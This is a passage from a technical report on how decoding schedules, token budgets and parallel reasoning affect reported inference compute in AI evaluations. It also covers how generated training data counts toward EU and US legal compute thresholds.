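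The cut-off can make AUP jump when accuracy barely changes. If a decoder is 80% accurate at a TPF of 1 and 75% accurate at a TPF of 10, its AUP is 720. If the second accuracy were 74.9%, the cut-off would exclude that setting and AUP would fall to 80. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, that 0.1-point difference in accuracy is about one answer.

The choice of which settings to report matters just as much. If the developers of the second decoder left out the slow setting and reported only 74.9% at a TPF of 10, its AUP would rise from 80 to 749. This is because the formula doesn't weight the first term and measures the five-point limit from the slowest setting reported. AUP comparisons should therefore start all methods from the same TPF, preferably one token per pass.

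Decoders that few users would consider equivalent can also get the same AUP. If the best accuracy on a task is 80%, a decoder that stays at 80% up to a TPF of 1.5 has an AUP of 120, and so does one with 40% accuracy at every TPF from 1 to 10.

AUP is independent of hardware, as *TAD* (2026) says, because it uses TPF instead of tokens per second. But TPF also leaves out the number of positions in each pass. The two-block decoder of Shen and colleagues would appear in AUP only as a gain, although it processes more positions per token. The method of Qian and colleagues also works on several blocks at once, so its AUP doesn't show whether the method saves arithmetic, or how much.

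*PIG* (2026) reports its results more transparently. For each benchmark, it gives the ratio of its TPF to that of the competing method's best setting, along with the difference in accuracy. Adding the same ratio for FLOP and for seconds would show how much extra arithmetic the higher TPF requires and how much time it saves.

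## Reporting the compute behind an evaluation result

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how much compute the evaluator lets it use. The model can reason for longer, try again after a wrong answer, explore several branches at once or direct a team of agents, and each of these can raise the score. Evaluators usually limit or report compute in tokens, dollars or hours. The same number of any of these units can involve different amounts of computation, so a score needs a description of the budget and how the model used it.

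### How much the budget changes a score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, mostly with much higher token limits than published tests use. The limits cover all the tokens the model reads and writes in one run. The table compares scores at the usual and new limits.

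| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
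| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have margins of error of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so their exact sizes are unreliable. The software rows look flat because the comparison starts from the highest token limit in use. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro differ 34-fold in the tokens they allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts lower and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

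Some of the improvement came from repeated attempts. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was right. Between the first submission and the best result, scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it didn't. Few users have a perfect checker to pick out the right answer. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. A report should therefore state the number of attempts, the feedback and the rule for choosing an answer, along with the token limit.

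The token budget can also change how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 80% of the time. On short cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI says the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

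A single score doesn't show whether more compute would have helped, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of score against budget. They take the scores at smaller budgets from partway through long runs. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, notes that separate short runs give the same curve only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent told it has 1 million tokens may work differently from one using the first million of a 10-million-token budget.

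### Why a token limit is not a compute limit

DiffusionGemma can write in two modes that take very different amounts of arithmetic per token. The table uses the averages from earlier sections, which are 7.7 billion FLOP per token in autoregressive mode and about 130 billion in diffusion mode, not counting attention or the prompt.

| Limit set by the evaluator | Autoregressive mode | Diffusion mode |
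|---|---|---|
| 10,000 output tokens | 77 trillion FLOP | 1,300 trillion FLOP |
| 1,000 trillion FLOP | 130,000 tokens | 7,600 tokens |
| One minute alone on an H100 | 12,000 tokens | more than 80,000 tokens |

METR reviews several ways to score agents, such as the score at a fixed expenditure or the expenditure needed for a fixed score, and lets "expenditure" mean money, tokens or time. When two systems use different decoding schedules, the choice of unit can decide which one ranks higher. With a token limit, diffusion mode gets 17 times as much compute as autoregressive mode. With a compute limit, autoregressive mode gets 17 times as many tokens as diffusion mode, and with a time limit it gets less than a sixth as many.

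Speculative decoding increases the compute used per output token without changing the text. If Gemma 4 checks five positions per pass and keeps an average of 1.4 tokens, it processes about 3.6 positions for each token that counts toward the limit.

For agents, the treatment of repeated input can matter even more than the schedule. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro come to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. They capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, so most of the total is probably earlier text that the agent software resent. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and its history grows by 1,000 tokens each time. It sends the model a total of 5.05 million tokens. Without a cache, the model processes all of them. A perfect cache cuts that about 50-fold, to the 100,000 that are new, but leaves the token count the same.

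The word "tokens" needs a definition. The same paper gives the usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens in a table but 64,000 output tokens in the text. It clearly states that its count excludes tokens from the separate model that grades some of the answers.

### Total work and the longest sequential path

When a model works on several branches at once, compute and waiting time need separate numbers. Total work is all the computation used to produce the answer. The longest sequential path is the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, and it sets the shortest possible wait.

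Suppose a model writes eight branches of 2,000 tokens in parallel and then merges them in a final passage of 500 tokens:

total work = 8 × 2,000 + 500 = 16,500 tokens

longest path = 2,000 + 500 = 2,500 tokens

A report that gave only the path would understate the work by a factor of 6.6. The path also depends on how evenly the branches divide the work. If one branch ran to 5,000 tokens and the others shrank to keep the total at 16,500, the path would more than double, to 5,500 tokens.

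The count of 16,500 covers only the tokens the model writes. The model also has to read the branches before the merge, which adds up to 16,000 positions and nearly doubles the arithmetic. Some designs avoid most of this reading. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), a parent thread starts several child threads and later reads only the message each one returns. With 200-token messages, the merge would read 1,600 positions instead of 16,000.

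With diffusion decoding, the path should be measured in passes rather than tokens. If DiffusionGemma took 12 denoising steps per block, each branch would need 103 passes and the merge 25, not counting the passes that read the input. The path would then be 128 passes, about a twentieth of the 2,500 in autoregressive mode. Total work would rise about 13-fold, from 16,500 positions to about 217,000. Both modes would produce the same number of tokens.

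### What studies of parallel reasoning found

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) report both quantities in *ThreadWeaver*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to split its reasoning into threads when parts of a problem are independent, and compared it with a sequential version trained on the same problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was almost the same, at 71.9% with threads and 72.2% without. The last two columns are calculated from the average token counts.

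| Benchmark | Sequential model, tokens | Threaded model, total | Threaded model, longest path | Change in work | Change in path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19,400 | 21,100 | 16,900 | +9% | −13% |
| AIME 2025 | 24,600 | 27,300 | 24,000 | +11% | −2% |
| AMC 2023 | 13,800 | 15,000 | 12,000 | +9% | −13% |
| MATH-500 | 7,200 | 7,700 | 6,400 | +7% | −11% |
| OlympiadBench | 15,200 | 15,500 | 12,800 | +2% | −16% |
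| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 8,400 | 7,300 | −21% | −31% |

On five of the six benchmarks, the model shortened the path but generated more tokens. On AIME 2025, it generated 11% more tokens with almost no reduction in the path. Path length and token count both fell only on Minerva Math.

Many papers divide a system's total tokens by its own longest path and call the result a speed-up. This ratio is a poor guide to speed, because extra text in parallel threads raises it. Lian and colleagues trained one version of their model with a different reward normalisation from the final model. On AIME 2024, that version generated 30,100 tokens with a longest path of 18,700, a ratio of 1.61. The final model's ratio was only 1.25, but its longest path was shorter and its accuracy was higher, at 79.9% instead of 74.8%. A speed-up should therefore compare the system's longest path with that of a good sequential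 model.

Decoding in parallel threads shortens the path, but it needs enough hardware to run the threads at the same time. On 50 problems from MATH-500, the threaded model took 142 seconds per problem on four GPUs, while ordinary decoding took 162 seconds on one. The threaded model was 1.14 times as fast but used 3.5 times as many GPU-seconds.

Column labels can also be misleading. *Parason* (2026) reports "saved tokens", which are the total minus the longest path. For the hard problems in AIME 2024, it lists a path of 29,000 tokens and 21,300 saved, so the model generated 50,300 tokens in total. The wait was shorter, but the model still had to compute the "saved" tokens. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) first has the model write a single line of reasoning, then branches where the model was uncertain. It used both fewer tokens (by 7 to 30%) and less time (by 38 to 57%) than running separate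 attempts in parallel from the start, at similar accuracy.

Papers on teams of agents use the same two quantities, often counted in steps. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tests agents that operate graphical interfaces. A planner hands out work in rounds. The "steps" column adds up the longest chain of steps from each round, so four workers that take ten steps each in one round appear as ten steps, the same as one worker. The column also excludes the planner's own reasoning. The paper defines a second ratio, total steps divided by the steps on those longest chains. Multiplying the column by this ratio gives the workers' total.

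*SwarmBench* (2026) uses time in seconds, dividing the summed time of all model and tool calls by the actual running time. Either approach rewards duplication, because two agents that run the same search in parallel double the total without adding anything useful. For this reason, *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) interprets its speed-up alongside answer quality, path length and total tokens.

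### What evaluators publish

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes the company's tests of the model. METR explains that the passing score for the card's AI research tasks is what a person achieved after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. This threshold describes the difficulty of the task, not the compute the model used to pass it.

Effort settings such as "high" are also hard to interpret, because each developer defines its own. In their main tests, McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. In *AI Trends*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, charts each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Two neighbouring points on the chart can therefore differ in effort as well as ability.

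METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is also in human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish exact running times for agents because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that longer time horizons could partly reflect rising spending on compute. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated costs by multiplying METR's public token counts by list prices, and concluded that Ord's method greatly overestimates the hourly cost of running models. Neither side can determine how much computation the agents used, because prices also include margins and discounts.

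AISI states a token budget with its time horizons. It says it now tests models at several budgets and is working on "minimum informative budgets", meaning budgets beyond which extra compute no longer lets models complete harder tasks.

The nonprofit ARC Prize reports compute in dollars. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so a system may be missing because it was too expensive rather than too weak. Some of the costs are provisional and based on another model's price. Entries in ARC Prize's Kaggle competition have to solve 120 tasks on a compute budget of $50, or 42 cents per task. By contrast, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986.

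Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines cost per task as token prices multiplied by the input, cached and output tokens used, weighted by benchmark. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it described it as the plain total cost divided by the number of tasks. On 30 July, Artificial Analysis updated the method, which raised the estimates slightly. A report of cost per task therefore needs to include the date and the index version.

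| Publisher | Unit | What a reader can recover | What a reader can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card with a human baseline | Hours of human work | How long the task takes a person | The model's compute, unless the card gives it separately |
| METR | Hours of human work, plus token counts | An estimated cost at list prices | Exact running time, operations |
| AISI | Total tokens | The score at each budget | Operations, for models with secret parameter counts |
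| ARC Prize | Dollars | What a run cost at the stated prices | Operations, and results above the cost limit |
| Artificial Analysis | Dollars, seconds and output tokens | Average cost, time and length per task | Operations, batch size, forward passes |

### A short reporting form

Peng and colleagues suggest FLOP per token, or throughput under fixed resources, as standard measures. Either would help, but both need context. The form below gives it for DiffusionGemma's 73.2% on GPQA Diamond with reasoning on. The reported entries come from Google DeepMind, and the calculated ones use the counting rules from earlier sections.

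| Entry | DiffusionGemma on GPQA Diamond | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | DiffusionGemma 26B-A4B, 3.85 billion active parameters | Reported; exact revision of the weights missing |
| Schedule and thresholds | Blocks of 256, at most 48 steps, stopping entropy 0.005, selection entropy 0.1, temperature 0.8 to 0.4 | Reported as recommended settings |
| Output tokens | 5,647 per answer | Reported; token limit missing |
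| Forward passes | 443 per answer, without the prompt pass | Reported |
| Positions processed | About 113,500 per answer, plus the prompt | Calculated; prompt length missing |
| FLOP estimate | About 870 trillion per answer, plus self-conditioning, attention and the prompt | Calculated |
| Longest sequential path | 443 passes, plus the prompt pass | Calculated; same as the total, since there is one branch |
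| Hardware and batch size | One H100 at 8 bits, one request at a time, 4.68 seconds per answer | Reported |
| Averaging rule | Mean over all samples | Reported; spread given only for denoising steps |
| Attempts | – | Missing: samples per question |
| Exclusions | Time to read the prompt | Reported; treatment of cut-off answers missing |

This is an unusually complete record, and a developer could fill most of the gaps from its own test settings. The bigger gap is in agent tasks. Google DeepMind gives scores for three Tau2 tests, in which the model completes tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company, but omits them from the efficiency table that lists tokens and passes. Repeated input is likely to matter most in these tests.

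### Checking a report by arithmetic

Readers can test many efficiency claims with the numbers in the report. The speed-up equals the ratio of tokens per forward (TPF) divided by the ratio of pass times. On the same hardware and software, a pass over many positions shouldn't take less time than a pass over one, so the speed-up in tokens per second can't exceed the TPF ratio. If a paper claims that a decoder with a TPF of 20 is 25 times as fast as autoregressive decoding, each of its larger passes would have to take 20% less time, so something else must have changed, such as the chip, the numerical precision or the serving software. DiffusionGemma's speed-up of 7.1 is well within this limit, since its TPF is 19.7. Gemma 4 with speculative decoding slightly exceeds it because of the mismatch in its published figures noted earlier (1.49 against 1.40).

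Answer length needs a separate check because shorter answers can also reduce the number of forward passes. Google DeepMind says DiffusionGemma needs less than 5% of the forward passes of the autoregressive Gemma 4. On the seven benchmarks with published lengths, DiffusionGemma averages 267 passes per answer, while Gemma 4 averages 7,207 tokens at one pass each. That comes to 3.7%, so the claim holds. But DiffusionGemma's answers are also 44% shorter, and at equal length it would need about 6.7% of the passes.

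DiffusionGemma's sampler runs at least two denoising steps per block and a storage pass between blocks, so its TPF can't exceed 128 for an answer that fits in one block, or about 85 for a long one. A higher figure would mean that the settings or the definition of TPF had changed.

Dividing tokens per forward pass (TPF) by tokens per second gives the time per pass, which readers can compare with the time needed to read the weights. Google DeepMind lists Nemotron Diffusion 14B at a TPF of 1.79 and 49 tokens per second, or 37 milliseconds per pass. If all 14 billion parameters are active, an H100 could read them at 16 bits in about 8 milliseconds. The reported speed is therefore possible, but the gap suggests that unoptimised software, as well as the decoding schedule, slows the model.

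The operations per second must also stay below the processor's peak. In the form above, 870 trillion FLOP in 4.68 seconds is about 186 trillion per second, or 9% of the H100's 8-bit peak.

For parallel reasoning, the total can't exceed the longest path multiplied by the largest number of branches. In the example with eight branches, the total of 16,500 is below the limit of 20,000 (8 × 2,500). A report can pass these tests and still be wrong, because its numbers can be consistent even if they omit failed runs or a second model.

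### Disclosure and trade secrets

Developers of closed models may object that such a form would give away trade secrets, and some entries could. Dividing the FLOP by twice the number of positions processed gives a rough count of active parameters, and sampler thresholds may be the result of extensive tuning. But the number of attempts, the token limit, the scoring rule and the exclusions reveal almost nothing about a model's design, so there is little reason to withhold them.

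A developer can publish the sensitive entries as ranges. If it reports FLOP per answer only to within a factor of three, outsiders can estimate the number of active parameters no more precisely than that. A tenfold range would reveal less about the model but would hide most of the 17-fold difference between DiffusionGemma's two modes.

Ratios are often more useful. Positions processed per output token, total work divided by the longest path, and compute at high effort relative to low effort describe the schedule without giving the model's size. But they don't allow a comparison of total compute between two companies. To make that comparison possible, an auditor could inspect the parameter counts and pass logs in confidence and confirm the published ranges. Developers already give evaluators some special access. For example, McFadyen and colleagues report that Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints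 of its Mythos Preview model for testing. A compute audit would also need the serving logs, which access to a model doesn't necessarily include.

Competitors can estimate a closed model's speed by timing their own requests to it. Google DeepMind did this for Mercury 2 by sending it benchmark questions and recording the total time of each request. It then fitted those times to a fixed delay plus a time per uncached prompt token and a time per output token. This gave 600 tokens per second across seven benchmarks and 489 across two of them. Inception, the model's developer, reports about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Artificial Analysis measured about 987 on undisclosed hardware. The missing details therefore mainly prevent readers from working out why the public figures differ by a factor of two.

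## Counting generated training data toward legal compute thresholds

Legal compute thresholds for AI models apply to the operations used in training. That total includes the inference used to generate synthetic training data, which is text written by other models. The compute per token for the forward passes that generate this text depends on the decoding schedule. A developer that multiplies the number of generated tokens by 2 FLOP per active parameter can therefore report far too little compute, sometimes by enough to make a model appear to be below a threshold it exceeds.

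### The European Union's counting rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. An explanatory note (recital) in the Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the total but gives no method for counting it.

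The method comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines listed no later revision.

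Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the model learns from synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, they should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data they discarded. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

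Developers may leave out the compute used for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in data generation
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
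- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- recomputing activations (a network's intermediate results) to save memory

These rules apply to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For the lower threshold, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so the passes that generate training text appear not to count.

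The Commission accepts any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of processors N, the time in seconds L, the peak speed of each processor H and the average utilisation U:

C = N · L · H · U

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in a full pass, which consists of a forward pass and a backward pass that computes how to adjust the weights. For large dense language models with P parameters and D training tokens, this comes to about 6PD. Generating text involves no backward pass, so the factor is 2 instead of 6. A developer that applied the 6PD formula to generated tokens would report three times the compute used to generate autoregressive text.

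With either method, developers count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. The true total must, in the developer's best judgement, be within 30% of the reported estimate.

### Five trillion tokens, three schedules

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of private training text. Autoregressive decoding takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole set. The table also applies two ratios worked out earlier, which are 2.25 positions per token for a speculative round that drafts eight tokens and yields four, and an average of about 13 for DiffusionGemma. The last column adds the compute to train another model of the same size on the text once, which is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6PD formula.

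| Decoding schedule | Positions per token | Generating the text, FLOP | Generating it and training on it, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Speculative | 2.25 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 5.25 × 10^24 |
| Diffusion | 13 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Only diffusion crosses the 10^25 threshold, and it does so before training starts. Generation alone would reach the threshold at 10 positions per token, and generation and training together would reach it at 7.

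Both ratios are only illustrative at this scale. The speculative ratio comes from one hypothetical round and leaves out the drafter. The diffusion ratio comes from a model with 26 times fewer active parameters, and a larger model might finish more or fewer tokens in each pass. DiffusionGemma's ratio also depends on the task and the method of averaging. Dividing total tokens by total passes gives 17 positions per token, which would raise the generation figure to 1.7 × 10^25. None of these figures includes attention, prompts or the sampler's arithmetic.

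A developer also has little reason to generate ordinary training text with a diffusion model. Latency matters little for this work, so a server can process very large batches, and autoregressive decoding has higher throughput at those batch sizes. Diffusion-generated training data is more likely to come from reinforcement learning on a diffusion model, where the model's own decoder normally produces the training samples.

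The amount of generated text the developer discards can affect the total as much as the decoding schedule does. If the 5 trillion tokens were the best tenth of the model's output, the model would have generated 50 trillion. Generating them autoregressively would take 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and any training compute would then push the total over the threshold.

### Estimates outside the error margin, and inside it

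A developer that counted only tokens would report 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP for generating the text under any decoding schedule. The 30% margin would cover a true value of up to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The true value is 125% above the estimate with speculative decoding and 1,200% above it with diffusion.

The Commission applies the margin to the overall estimate, so a large amount of accurately counted training compute can make the error small enough to fall within it. Including the compute for training on the text, the token-based estimate is 4.0 × 10^24. The total with speculative decoding is 31% higher, just outside the margin, and the total with diffusion is four times as high.

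An estimate can also be within the allowed margin of error but below the threshold when the true total is above it. Suppose the developer trains the same model on other text as well, using another 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The token-based estimate is 9.0 × 10^24, but with speculative decoding the true total is 1.025 × 10^25. The true total is 14% higher than the estimate, so the estimate meets the accuracy standard even though the model exceeds the threshold.

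The guidelines don't directly address this situation, but the notification rule partly covers it. The European Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main training run. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 threshold, and this can apply before training ends if crossing is reasonably likely. A cautious developer with a 30% margin would therefore treat any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 as a possible crossing, since 1.3 times that is about 10^25. This is an interpretation, and the Commission doesn't specify such a buffer.

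Adaptive stopping makes compute harder to estimate in advance, because the number of passes isn't known until the text is generated. A developer can generate a pilot sample with the planned settings, record the positions processed, and scale the result up. The pilot prompts need to match those in the full run, since DiffusionGemma's ratio ranged from 12 to 21 positions per token across six benchmarks with reasoning on. Developers below the threshold still have to monitor their compute, and for generated text they could do so by keeping a running total of positions processed.

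The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and describe the method. For generated text, a useful description would include the number of active parameters, the number of tokens kept and discarded, and the number of positions processed per token. Without the number of positions, an official couldn't tell whether a reported 1.0 × 10^24 counted every position processed or only the tokens.

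### Where the wording leaves room

The guidelines don't mention speculative decoding, diffusion decoding or denoising steps. The table separates what the Commission wrote from the questions that remain.

| Case | Wording | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected drafts | Count the forward passes that generate private data, including discarded data | Is a token that never entered the text "discarded data"? |
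| Repeated passes over the same positions | Count forward passes, but leave out recomputed activations | Is a denoising step a recomputation? |
| Reinforcement-learning samples | Count compute that contributes to capabilities, but leave out training reward models | Are the samples synthetic data, and does running the reward model count? |
| Poor batches of text | Count discarded samples, but leave out failed experiments | When does a batch with few usable samples become a failed experiment? |
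| Text from another company's model | Count the forward passes for private data | How can a buyer estimate passes it can't observe? |
| Integer arithmetic | Count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision | Do integer operations count? |

The rule is probably best read as counting all the operations spent on rejected drafts. It refers to forward passes, and a pass that checks nine positions helps generate the text even if most of the draft is wrong. The drafter's passes count for the same reason. The Act sets its threshold on the computation used, even if less would have been enough. A developer could still object that the Commission counts discarded samples because they were necessary to obtain the selected ones, whereas plain autoregressive decoding would have produced equivalent text without any drafts.

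The exclusion for recomputed activations most likely refers to a common training technique rather than to diffusion's denoising steps. The backward pass uses the activations from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software discards some and recomputes them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds roughly one forward pass, which raises the operations from 6 to 8 per parameter per token. This recomputation repeats earlier results, whereas a denoising step produces new predictions because the tokens in the block have changed. On that reading, all of DiffusionGemma's denoising steps count.

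The exclusion fits some autoregressive systems better. A server that runs short of memory may delete a request's KV cache and rebuild it later by processing the same tokens again. This is recomputation to save memory, although it happens during generation instead of training. A developer could reasonably leave this compute out of the total if they documented the choice.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem, a scoring system such as a reward model rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The answers are private data generated for training, so the passes that write them should count, even for answers the software later drops. The Commission excludes only the training of the reward model. Running the reward model to score answers contributes to the final model's capabilities, so the general rule seems to include those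 passes.

The decoding schedule can determine whether generating these samples or training on them takes more compute. Generating an answer autoregressively takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on it once takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If the schedule processes 13 positions for each token generated, generation takes 26 FLOP per parameter per token and accounts for 81%.

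The difference between a discarded sample and a failed experiment is whether the developer uses any of the generated text. If a developer generates 5 trillion tokens and deletes them all as worthless, the compute appears to fall under the exclusion. If it keeps 1% for training, the compute used to generate the discarded 99% counts too. A developer near the threshold would therefore have an incentive to label poor batches as experiments.

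Bought text may be the hardest case in practice. The rule also covers data that the developer didn't generate itself, so private text from another company's model should count. The buyer usually knows the number of tokens and the price, but not the model's active parameters or decoding schedule. The earlier calculation showed that a price can give an upper limit on compute around 90 times too high, so an outside buyer can't estimate the compute to within 30% without the seller's help.

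Some servers use integer arithmetic to run models faster. The Act refers to floating-point operations, so a literal reading could exclude integer operations used to generate text. The instruction to count all operations equally supports including them, since changing the number format doesn't change how much computation the model does.

If a developer published the generated text, the exclusion for public data would remove the compute used to generate it from the count. In the example, releasing the 5 trillion diffusion tokens would reduce the developer's total from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the training run or the resulting model.

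### Utilisation in the hardware formula

The formula gives the number of operations only if utilisation means the share of peak arithmetic that a processor performs, not the share of time it is busy. The two can differ greatly during generation.

Both hardware-based examples from the European Commission assume 50% utilisation. For a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, this gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 50% may be fair for training, which processes many tokens at once. But when DiffusionGemma handled a single request, it used about 0.09% of the H100's 8-bit peak in autoregressive mode and 9.5% in diffusion mode. The 50% figure would overstate the operations more than 500-fold in the first mode and about fivefold in the second. Large batches would narrow the gap, but the developer would still have to measure utilisation during generation.

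The definition of useful work can cause an error in the other direction. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying output tokens per second by 2 FLOP per active parameter and dividing by the hardware's peak. For DiffusionGemma in diffusion mode, this gives about 0.6% instead of 9.5%, because it counts each token as one position. A developer who puts the lower figure into the hardware formula gets the token-based estimate again, with the same error.

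The peak speed also has to match the precision of the arithmetic. The guidelines don't specify which peak to use when training runs at one precision and generation at another. On an H100, multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak would double the estimate.

A log of positions processed is therefore a better starting point than chip-hours for generated text. The hardware formula is still a useful check if the operator measures the arithmetic the processor actually performs, which automatically includes rejected drafts and repeated passes.

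### California's threshold and the proposal for 10^25 in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The count includes compute used for later fine-tuning and modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

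Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that New York and Illinois use the same figure, 10^26. The article says only a handful of models exceed it today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The decoding schedule matters much less in the example at this threshold, which generated text would reach only after about 38 trillion tokens at DiffusionGemma's ratio, or 500 trillion with autoregressive decoding.

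The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also uses the figure of 10^26. Its count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Samples generated during reinforcement learning therefore seem to count. It is less clear whether text generated for the original run does, because the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating a dataset happens before the training run. A regulator could answer that the model "was trained using" that compute, and that the word "includes" leaves the list open. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, name synthetic data but not reinforcement-learning samples.

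The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. The European Commission can adjust its own threshold, and can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

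Anthropic (2026) makes a competing proposal in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. It recommends rules for developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the same figure the EU uses, and who also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual spending on AI research and development above $1 billion. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The framework's scope provisions don't define which operations count as training.

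In October, a draft bill based on the framework began to circulate in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the two are connected, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language and was shared with a small number of congressional offices.

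David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the threshold.

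Sacks has a point about compute alone, because a threshold that far below the leading models would cover many models that nobody considers frontier. But the framework's second condition exempts developers that earn less than $500 million from AI and spend less than $1 billion on research, however much compute they use. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the framework would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. If the bill keeps this condition, the burden on small startups would be limited, and the disagreement is mainly about how many companies will grow past either amount.

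Neither side of this dispute has focused on how to count the compute. The table shows why the definition matters, using the example in which one model generates 5 trillion tokens by diffusion and another trains on them.

| Rule | Threshold | What the count includes | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the guidelines | 10^25 FLOP | All compute that contributes to capabilities, including private synthetic data | Over, at 1.6 × 10^25 |
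| California | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Training, later fine-tuning and modifications | Under, however generation counts |
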